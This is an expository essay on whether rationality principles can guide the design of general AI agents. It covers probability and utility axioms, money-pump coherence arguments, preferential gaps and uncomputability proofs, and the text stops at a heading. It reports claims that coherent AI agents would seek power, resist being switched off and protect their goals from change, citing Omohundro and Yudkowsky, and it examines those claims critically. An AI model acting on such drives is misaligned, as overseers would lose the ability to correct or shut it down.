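# Whether principles of rationality can guide the design of general AI agents, given that ideal rationality is not computable

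## What rationality principles are and three ways they could guide design

A rationality principle is a general rule for belief or choice, such as obeying the axioms of probability or taking the action with the best expected result. Economists, statisticians and philosophers worked out most of these rules in the twentieth century to describe how people ought to reason under uncertainty. Researchers in artificial intelligence then applied them to machines. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) expected the economic theory of rational choice to become as important as mathematical logic for mechanising reasoning.

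A general AI agent is a system that can act on many kinds of problem, so nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet. Principles of rationality are attractive because they apply to every belief and every choice. Designers might use them to work out how to build such an agent, or to predict how it will behave, before anyone has one to study. The mathematical objection is that no program can satisfy the principles in full. An agent that did satisfy them exactly, with no limit on computation, would be an ideal agent. Every real agent is a bounded agent, with finite time, memory and computing power, and it is an open question how much we can learn about bounded agents from a theory of ideal ones.

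### Rules for belief

The rules for belief apply to credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The probability axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives them, are these:

- No credence is negative.
- The credences in all the possibilities together sum to 1.
- The credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

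Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation breaks the rules of probability, because exactly one of the two must be true, so the credences should add up to 1 rather than 1.05.

A further rule, conditionalization, governs change. When an agent learns some evidence E, and nothing else, its new credence in any proposition X should be

new credence in X = (old credence in X and E together) / (old credence in E).

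Suppose an engineer assigns a credence of 0.2 to "the pump is broken and the alarm will sound", 0.1 to "the pump is fine and the alarm will sound anyway", and 0.7 to "the pump is fine and the alarm will stay silent". When the alarm sounds, the engineer's credence in the third possibility drops to zero. The engineer then divides the other two credences by their sum, 0.3, to get 2/3 and 1/3, so the broken pump remains twice as likely as the false alarm.

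These rules constrain how beliefs fit together but do little to determine what to believe. After seeing a hundred black ravens, one coherent agent may become more confident that the next raven will be black and another less confident, depending on their starting credences. Bayesians disagree over whether any further rule should narrow the choice of starting credences.

### Rules for choice

For choice the central principle is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all the outcomes s that might follow, of the probability of each outcome times its utility:

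EU(A) = Σ p(s, if A) × u(s).

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble and an outcome worth 6 for certain. The gamble has a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of one worth −20. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so an agent following the principle would take the gamble. These numbers are utilities, so they already include any dislike of losing. If they were dollars, a cautious person might give the $20 loss a utility of −35 and keep utilities of 10 and 6 for the two gains. The gamble's expected utility would then be 5.5, and a person following the same principle would take the sure $6.

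It is natural to ask where such numbers come from, and why anyone should average them in this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered both questions in the 1940s by starting from preferences between lotteries, that is, options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. They imposed four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out:

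- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option.

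The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity makes utilities measurable. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

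Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that a richer set of axioms on preferences yields both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. From here on, we call an agent coherent when its beliefs fit the probability axioms and its preferences fit some utility function.

All of the axioms are open to dispute. Many philosophers doubt Completeness, because a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty. The usual defence of Transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it began, which makes it a "money pump".

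The theorem also leaves open how an agent makes its choices. Doyle distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent reaches by calculating and comparing, from implicitly rational ones, which are best however the agent reached them. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes may choose as well as one who calculates and compares every option. Doyle thought designers should normally look for implicitly rational procedures, because they expect these to need less computation.

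### Logical omniscience

The probability axioms require logical omniscience, which means having credence 1 in every logical truth, however long or obscure. This follows because the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned the method of truth tables and is considering Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The formula is true under all four assignments of truth values to p and q, so the axioms require the student to be certain of it at first sight. Yet a student who starts out unsure and grows more confident with each completed row of the truth table seems perfectly reasonable. Pettigrew defends a weaker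 set of rules for such a student, but holds that the full requirement remains correct for ideal agents with unlimited processing and storage.

Under the axioms, an agent cannot be more confident in a statement than in its logical consequences, so an agent that is certain of the rules of arithmetic must also be certain of the millionth digit of pi. Philosophers call it logical uncertainty when an agent is unsure of an answer that follows from what it knows, because it has not yet worked the answer out.

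Conditionalization has the same limitation, since it changes credences only when new evidence arrives. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity entailed a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded at least fifty years before. He rightly became more confident in his theory, though he had observed nothing new. An ideal agent would not have needed the calculation, because its credences would have reflected the result from the start. A theory of belief in which computing never changes credences therefore leaves out a great deal about a machine whose main activity is computing.

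Some Bayesians weaken the axioms so that an agent need not assign a credence to every logical truth, but any credence it does assign to one must equal 1. This doesn't help an agent that must act on an unproved statement and needs an intermediate degree of confidence in it to do so.

### Target, prediction and yardstick

Discussions of rational machines often conflate three uses of these principles. A designer may treat a principle as a target and try to build an agent that satisfies it. A forecaster may treat it as a prediction and expect capable agents to satisfy it, whether or not anyone designed them to. An evaluator may treat it as a yardstick and measure how far an agent falls short. Doyle separates descriptive uses of rationality, which analyse reasoning and action, from normative uses, which set a standard of correctness. Target and yardstick are both normative, but they should be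 considered separately because a standard can be useful for measurement even when nobody can build an agent that meets it.

The full theory already works as a target in small problems. Pettigrew describes an observer who must decide between two hypotheses about a coin's bias after twenty tosses. The hypotheses and possible sequences are easy to list, the logical relations among them are plain, and an ordinary statistics program can apply the axioms. Savage recommended cutting decisions down to such "small worlds". A general agent has no fixed list of hypotheses, and the word "rational" is also less definite in its case. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found no unified definition of a rational agent. The aims they list range from maximising expected utility with every action to doing as well as the available computing resources allow.

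In practice, rationality principles are perhaps most commonly used as a yardstick. According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), to call an artificial system rational is to compare its behaviour with a benchmark. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives a human example, in which a reflective adult who checks many beliefs for consistency comes closer to the ideal than a young child who checks few, though neither could check them all. Using the ideal as a yardstick does not require always pursuing it. Doyle points out that removing an inconsistency may be irrational if finding it would take too long.

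A principle can serve one of these purposes but not another. The Independence axiom is a well-known example. In 1953 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket; the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Both pay nothing on the other tickets. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

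No utility function fits both answers. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first answer implies that u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). The second answer implies the reverse of this last inequality. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same under both options, so by Independence they should make no difference to which option is preferred.

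Independence therefore fails as a prediction of what people do. It could still be a sensible target for a program that buys and sells risky assets, and an evaluator could count how often a person or a machine departs from it. Defenders of the people in Allais's example reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just winning nothing. If the two count as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. But the more freely a theorist may redescribe outcomes to fit the choices, the less the principle predicts.

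### Uncomputable, intractable, too slow

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step. Given an input, it either halts with an answer or runs forever. In the theory of computation, the machine has unlimited memory and time, so limits proved there apply to any hardware. A task is computable if some program always halts with the right answer, and uncomputable otherwise.

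The standard example of an uncomputable task is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt if and only if a conjecture that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 is false. Running the program would eventually show that it halts, if it does, but could never show that it runs forever.

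Turing's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. For any one program, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, although we may not know which. The obstacle therefore matters most for a general agent, which may face any question. Ideal rationality is uncomputable in the same sense, though that needs a separate proof.

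Other tasks are computable but intractable, which means that the computation they require grows too fast with the size of the problem. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked what it would take to check a person's beliefs for consistency. With 140 logically independent beliefs, a full truth table has 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) The encyclopedia estimates that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. Cleverer methods succeed in many cases, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Better hardware helps very little, since a computer a thousand times faster could check the full table for only about ten more beliefs in the same time.

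A task can also be tractable but not feasible, because no program on the available machine can finish in time for the action to be useful. Feasibility therefore depends on the deadline as well as the task. Doctors in an emergency room, for example, have far less time for a diagnosis than doctors in a surgery. Doyle gives the example of a soldier who dives to the ground at the whistle of a shell. The habit takes little effort, and the shell may land before he can work out whether it is a real danger. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list "calculative rationality" among the aims of AI research, meaning an agent that would eventually arrive at the best choice but may arrive too late. Such an agent could be useless in practice even though it satisfies the principle.

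These obstacles are most damaging to the use of the principles as an exact target. They also limit their use as a yardstick, because whoever measures an agent's coherence has limits too. To check whether an agent's 140 beliefs are consistent, an evaluator would have to work through the same truth table as the agent.

### Simon's starting point

The study of limited agents as a subject in its own right goes back to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economists assumed that this man knew his surroundings clearly and in detail, had stable preferences, and could compute the best course open to him. Simon thought that recent work on business firms had cast great doubt on this model. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he set the task of replacing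 "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms could manage with the information and computing capacity they have.

The name "bounded rationality" came two years later, in his book *Models of Man*. Simon's best-known proposal was that people satisfice, meaning that they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, instead of searching for the best. Satisficing changes the standard of choice to suit the chooser. Some later AI researchers kept the idea of a best choice but applied it to the program rather than the action. They asked which program would perform best among those a given machine can run, a standard known as bounded optimality.

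## The argument that capable agents will be coherent

Some AI safety researchers use principles of rationality to predict how future AI agents will behave. They expect any sufficiently capable agent to act as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever methods its designers used, because an agent that acted otherwise would give up things it values and get nothing in return. If they are right, forecasters could predict some things about future agents without knowing how those agents work inside.

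The argument relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is a course of action for which another available one is never worse and sometimes better. It runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences fit no utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will have preferences that fit some utility function.

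The argument's conclusion is only about how agents behave. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) distinguishes an agent that stores probabilities and utilities and calculates with them from one that merely chooses as if it did. The weaker claim, that an agent chooses as if it calculated this way, is enough for predicting its behaviour. Many advocates of the argument also infer that a coherent agent will gather resources, seek power and resist attempts to switch it off, but that inference needs a further premise about what the agent's utility function rewards.

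### Taxi rides and a two-cent switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's main advocates, wrote about it for Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. His first example, in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. The traveller will pay $50 for a taxi to whichever city they prefer to the one they are in. Starting in Berkeley, they take three rides and arrive back in Berkeley with $150 less. This is a mistake however much the traveller likes each city, because they could have stayed in Berkeley and kept the money.

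The other example uses a simplified version of Allais's choices. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. As with the original choices, no utility function fits both preferences.

Yudkowsky describes a game in which this inconsistency loses the agent money. Two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99, and a switch has two settings. At setting A, the agent wins $1 million if the number is 90 or above. At setting B, it wins $5 million if the number is 91 or above. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays one cent to move it to B because it prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Someone then rolls the die for the tens digit. If it shows 9, setting A now guarantees $1 million, while setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another cent to move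 the switch back to A. If it shows anything else, the agent can't win under either setting and has wasted its first cent. Either way, the agent would have done better to leave the switch alone.

Both agents lose money partly because they don't look ahead. Suppose the traveller knows that it will get one offer of each ride, in order. It can predict that from San Jose it would go on to Berkeley, so taking the ride to San Jose would mean ending up back in Berkeley, which it likes less than San Francisco. It therefore stops in San Francisco after one fare, and has no reason to regret it. Likewise, an agent that foresees paying to move the switch back will not pay to move it at all. Philosophers have responded with more elaborate money pumps, which are sequences of trades designed to exploit even an agent that knows every offer in advance. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson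 tries to defend the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms this way.

Yudkowsky took the taxi-ride example from Steve Omohundro, whose papers of 2007 and 2008 are the usual starting point for the argument about AI. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without its axioms, from the absence of "vulnerabilities" (ways of losing resources without any benefit). In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that AI systems would want to be rational, turn their goals into utility functions, and then protect those functions from change. By "artificial intelligence" he meant a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them, so he took goals as given. Later writers have sometimes tried to derive an agent's goals from its coherence, which is much harder.

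### What the theorems prove

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky described a large family of "coherence theorems" that all lead to expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems people cite as coherence theorems shows that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function is liable to follow dominated strategies.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy their four axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Neither this theorem nor Savage's establishes whether an agent that breaks the theorem's axioms will ever lose anything.

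Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they apply to beliefs rather than preferences. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 60% to a coin landing heads and 70% to it landing tails. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Exactly one ticket will win, so if they buy both, they pay $1.30 to receive $1. An agent can avoid all such bets by obeying the probability axioms and still have preferences that fit no utility function. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. It shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions must behave like probabilities.

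Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It concerns policies, which are rules that pick an action for each observation the agent might make. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances. But the theorem applies only to an agent that can already rank all the possible results of its actions in each circumstance.

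One of Yudkowsky's examples depends on the same condition. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that will save one life but refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three, he could swap the purchases and save two more lives with $900,000 left over. To avoid such waste, Robert must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with very large purchases. But his aim of saving as many lives as possible already ranks every pair of results. If Robert instead cared about both children and old people but had no settled view on how to trade one against the other, he would still be wasteful if he passed up a plan that saved more of one group and no fewer of the other. Avoiding that waste rules out some plans, but it doesn't require him to have a view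 on every remaining pair.

One reply to Thornley is that all theorems have conditions, and plain-English summaries naturally leave some out. It is easy to prove, for example, that if an agent can put a price on every swap and no sequence of swaps will drain its money, it has no circular preferences. Thornley accepts such results but objects that they do not show that an agent maximises expected utility unless its preferences are complete, and that nobody has proved that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid losses.

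### Preferences with gaps

An agent that has to choose between two options can still violate the Completeness axiom, because it can lack a preference between them without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold $10 will choose the first pot once it holds $11. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with such gaps, because if two options had the same utility, any improvement to one would make the agent prefer it.

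Gustafsson discusses a money pump against such agents, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A-minus. It faces two choices in turn:

- At the first, it can take A or move on.
- If it moves on, it can take B or A-minus.

The agent may turn down A, since it does not prefer A to B. It may then take A-minus, since it does not prefer B to A-minus. It would end up with A-minus when it could have had A, even though it knew both choices in advance.

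Thornley points out that the agent's preferences allow this outcome but don't require it. In the taxi example, the traveller pays for each ride because it prefers the next city. Here the agent could just as well take A at the start or B at the end, and either choice would avoid the loss. The agent can be sure of avoiding it by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has turned down A, it will then take B rather than A-minus, because it likes A-minus less than A.

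A capable agent might abandon the rule if the rule sometimes made it choose an option it liked less. Thornley argues that this never happens if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down an option X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would force a worse choice only if it forbade Y, because the agent likes Y less than X, and left only Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. But then the agent would like both Y and Z less than X, so it would have foreseen this and taken X earlier.

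Gaps in an agent's preferences also weaken the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume that preferences are complete. The taxi rides are a small example of the problem, since they count against circular preferences but transitivity rules out more than those. An agent might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefer C to A. These preferences violate transitivity, but they contain no circle of strict preferences for a taxi driver to exploit.

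A defender of completeness may object that a rational agent should consider only the options it still has. When the agent chooses between B and A-minus, it can no longer get A, so it seems odd for A to affect the choice. This objection might matter to whether Thornley's rule is rational, which is the subject of Gustafsson's book. But a forecast about AI depends on a different claim, that capable agents won't use such a rule. Since the agent has no preference between B and A-minus, it gives up nothing by choosing between them based on past offers, and it has a good practical reason to do so.

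Bales replies in a footnote that he and Thornley are asking different questions. Bales wants a model that predicts what advanced AI will do, and he treats preferences as dispositions to choose. He takes Thornley to be asking whether such systems will actually decide by maximising expected utility. For his own purpose, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds, but he doesn't give the argument. But in principle, behaviour can reveal a gap in preferences. An agent that sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, and still does so when a dollar is added to the egg, is not behaving as if it were indifferent between the two.

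John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a more substantial reply, which is that an agent with gaps may have reason to close them. Consider a committee of two members that accepts an offer only when neither objects. Its preferences have a gap wherever the members disagree. Suppose that the committee will receive one of two offers, each with a probability of one half:

| | First member | Second member |
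|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Offer 2 | −1 | +3 |

If the members wait until they know which offer has arrived, one of them will object and both will get zero. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. Both prefer the agreement, so making it leaves the committee better off by its own standards. The committee will then act like a single agent that maximises the sum of the two members' utilities. With enough deals of this kind, it would behave as if its preferences were complete.

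This gives an agent a reason to become more coherent even if nobody tries to exploit it. But the members have to know roughly which offers to expect, and the committee has to keep to the deal even if one member comes to regret it. If no deal would benefit both members, the gap in the agent's preferences remains. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore suggests that an agent that can plan ahead and bind itself is more likely to have complete preferences, but it doesn't show that every capable agent will have them.

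There is also a problem with the Continuity axiom. An agent violates it if it prefers A to B and B to C, but would always take B for certain over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Bales notes that nobody has found a way to guarantee that such an agent loses. The closest anyone has come is to show that it will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, 0.01% or smaller still. The agent gets something for its penny each time, though paying may seem foolish.

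An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might well behave like this. It would not necessarily be easy to cheat, either. If a stranger asked it for £100 and promised to prevent infinite suffering in return, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. Bales suggests that theorists could keep Continuity as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and use a less restrictive model of advanced agents. The less restrictive model may be too permissive to predict much.

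### Whether capable agents would avoid losses

The other premise is that sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies. In Bales's reconstruction of the argument for it, developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will keep the most capable ones. Being exploitable makes an agent less competent, so this process should remove the weakness. But Bales rejects the premise. In a summary of the paper, Harris lists "AI will avoid exploitation" among three claims that Bales considers false.

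The case is strongest for losses that are large and easy to see. According to Arbital, an agent that has wasted $150 on taxis may notice and change its behaviour, or its programmers may step in to avoid paying for the rides. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, training would tend to discourage the loop. Even an agent or programmer who has never heard of the transitivity axiom can see that the money is gone and that the agent got nothing for it.

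The premise is less plausible for losses that an agent could suffer but never does. A money pump shows that some possible sequence of offers would exploit the agent, but if nobody ever makes those offers, the agent loses nothing and training has nothing to correct. Arbital notes that experimenters can easily get people to express inconsistent preferences, especially when they bury the inconsistency among other questions. Yet the same people hold down jobs and manage their money, and most never meet anyone who tries to exploit their inconsistency through repeated trades.

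AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Katja Grace wrote, lists conditions of roughly this kind for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

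An agent might fail any of these conditions. Inconsistencies can be hard to find because they may depend on how many preferences relate to each other. The condition about motivation is also not obviously met. A traveller who has just paid for three rides might conclude that circular preferences are a mistake. But they wanted each ride when they bought it, so they could instead conclude that the rides were worth the $150. They would

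 regard the $150 as a loss only if they trusted their preference for money more than their preferences between cities.

Developers could make the correction themselves, but the agent would then move towards what its developers want, and it would become more coherent only to the extent that their own preferences were coherent. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any bounded agent. He defends the weaker claim that people will not be able to predict an advanced agent's particular lapses in coherence.

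### From coherence to goals

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that we can't predict anything about what an advanced agent will do just from knowing that it is coherent, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

His construction starts with the rule that determines any given agent's action after each possible history. It then defines a utility function that awards one point whenever the agent follows that rule and no points otherwise. Over ten steps the agent scores ten, and any departure from the rule would score less. The construction works for a robot that twitches according to a fixed list of random movements, and for a program that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit them, because they aren't trying to keep anything.

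The construction also makes the taxi rides coherent, because if outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may value a history in which it goes round in a circle and pays for three rides. Redescribing the outcomes of Allais's choices raised the same difficulty.

The natural reply is that the utility function should apply to states of the world. Suppose the traveller's utility depends only on which city it is in and how much money it has, and that more money is always better. Being in Berkeley with $150 less is then worse than being in Berkeley with the money, so no such function can make the round trip the best choice. Utility functions over states therefore do constrain behaviour, and Yudkowsky's examples make sense only if he meant something like this.

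Yet the theorems apply to any set of outcomes, and nothing in them favors states over histories. Some ordinary goals concern histories, such as an author's wish that at least one person read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world in the final year would not show whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or false. Exact states also never recur. The traveller who returns to Berkeley is older and remembers the journey, so its state is not exactly the same as when it left.

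A better version of the reply counts histories as the same outcome when they differ only in ways that don't affect how the agent is shaped. Training would presumably not favor one random sequence of twitches over another. If both count as the same outcome, no utility function can reward the robot for following its particular list. Similarly, a training process that scores results would work against any preference for expensive round trips. This gives some content back to the claim that advanced agents will be coherent, but the content comes from facts about how people train AI. Shah accepted that people are likely to build systems with goals, and denied only that the theorems show it.

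Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that even if coherence doesn't logically require goals, an agent that becomes more coherent may usually become more goal-directed. A more goal-directed agent more consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly objects that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

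Grace asks what would happen if an agent with ordinary but slightly inconsistent preferences became coherent. Her example is a creature that is indifferent to trading blue balls for a red one at any rate between ten and fifteen to one. It would probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride dolphins, or to want one exact sequence of trades. Its aims would stay much the same, but it would waste less effort working against itself. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that rotates among three chief executives, who spend much of their time undoing one another's policies. With a single consistent policy, the company would get further in whichever direction it chose.

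This account is plausible for an agent that starts out with preferences about things like money or points, as Grace expects most AI systems with preferences to do. It doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no preferences that its choices could frustrate. Grace presents her account as a set of hypotheses, and testing them would require observations of real systems. AI Impacts concludes that agents with preferences face some pressure to become more coherent and more goal-directed, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter. The pressure is presumably greater on a program that trades all day against people looking for its mistakes than on one that never loses anything by being inconsistent.

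## Why no program can be ideally rational

There is a limit to how coherent a program can be, however strong the pressure on it to become more coherent. One proof shows that an ideally rational program could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

### Paying for the right answer

Imagine an agent that is a program. Anyone can give it a written description of a choice, and it always halts after naming the option that is in fact best for it. Suppose that it also prefers more money to less. Someone could then use it as follows:

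1. Take any program and any input to that program.
2. Write an offer with two options. YES pays $10 if the program eventually halts on that input, and nothing otherwise. NO pays $10 if the program runs forever, and nothing otherwise.
3. Run the agent on the offer and read off its choice.

The agent always takes the option that pays, so its choice is always the right answer. Writing the offer and running the agent are both mechanical steps, so a single program could do both and solve the halting problem. No such program exists, so the agent can't exist.

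For any given agent, the usual proof of Turing's theorem shows how to construct an offer that the agent will get wrong. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program and asks the agent whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the agent answers YES and halts if it answers NO. If the agent is asked whether D halts on D's own text, either answer will be wrong, because D does the opposite of what the agent says.

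This argument shows only that no program can answer every such question correctly. A program can answer any finite list of questions by storing a table of the answers, and sometimes it can store much less. If an agent knows how many of a million programs eventually halt, it can run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and conclude that the rest never will. This number fits into 20 bits. But no program can work out the right number for every list of programs.

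It is also unclear who would pay the agent. If the program never halts and the agent correctly chooses NO, no general method can confirm that the $10 is due. In a world that a computer could simulate, nobody could run this game reliably for every program.

A more important reply is that maximising expected utility does not require an agent to be right. An agent that is 70% confident that a program halts expects $7 from YES and $3 from NO. If it chooses YES, it has followed the principle, even if the program runs forever. An agent that is itself a program can always choose this way if it can assign some credence to each question. But its credences then can't all satisfy the probability axioms.

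To see why, take an agent that is certain of the rules of arithmetic and can compute a credence in any statement about what a program will print. Let R be a program that contains a copy of this agent. R computes the agent's credence in the statement "R prints 1". It then prints 0 if that credence is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. (There is a standard technique for writing programs that refer to their own text.)

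The agent always finishes its computation, so R always halts, and anyone could check R's output in a finite number of steps. The output therefore follows from the rules of arithmetic, and logical omniscience requires the agent to be certain of it. But the agent's credence that R would print 1 was at most 1/2 if R prints 1, and more than 1/2 if R prints 0.

A program with opinions about all such statements must therefore give up logical omniscience, even if it maximises expected utility by its own estimates. Another agent could run R on an ordinary computer and use the result to settle a bet, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on a payment that nobody could make. An agent with opinions about fewer statements can still be perfectly coherent. For the general case, researchers need another standard for a program's credences, and logical induction is one attempt to provide it.

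### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The same trick works against a program that only predicts. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a version of it against Rudolf Carnap, who was seeking formal rules for learning from experience. As *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reconstructs the argument, Putnam required a universal prediction method to be a program and to eventually predict correctly on any sequence that a program could generate. He then proved that no method can meet both conditions.

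Suppose a predictor receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. We can defeat it by running it on the bits so far and choosing whichever next bit it assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to try this on. If n₁ of the first n bits were 1s, the rule gives a probability of (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. A common way to score such predictions is by their log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came next. A correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing, and a probability of 1/2 costs 1. The first six steps are:

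| Bits so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Next bit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The total loss is about 7.1. A predictor that assigned probability 1/2 to each bit would have a loss of 6, and one that predicted the alternation of 0 and 1 with certainty would have a loss of 0. Laplace's rule cannot detect the pattern because it only counts how often each bit has appeared.

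A programmer could fix this by making the predictor recognize alternating sequences. But the improved predictor is also a program, so the same construction gives a new sequence that defeats it. The predictor assigns each bit of that sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss after n bits is at least n. Yet the sequence is regular in the sense that a program containing a copy of the predictor can generate every bit of it.

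Giving up Putnam's condition that the method be a program makes the other condition easy to meet. Imagine a list of all the computable ways of assigning probabilities to sequences, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, with a positive weight for each. The weights add up to no more than 1. The mixture

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

is a weighted average of all their probabilities for the sequence x. Since ξ(x) can never be less than wᵢμᵢ(x), the mixture's total loss can never exceed that of predictor i by more than −log₂ wᵢ. If a predictor has a weight of 1/1024, the mixture loses at most 10 more than that predictor does, however long the sequence. But no program can compute this mixture, because no program can pick out exactly those programs that always produce a probability and never get stuck.

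Limiting nature to sequences that a program could generate might seem unfair, so Sterkenburg also considers the more modest aim of doing about as well as any program could on whatever sequence occurs. The mixture achieves this too, because the bound on its loss holds for every sequence. But if people can only use predictors that are programs, they can't use the mixture.

### Powerful predictors are complex

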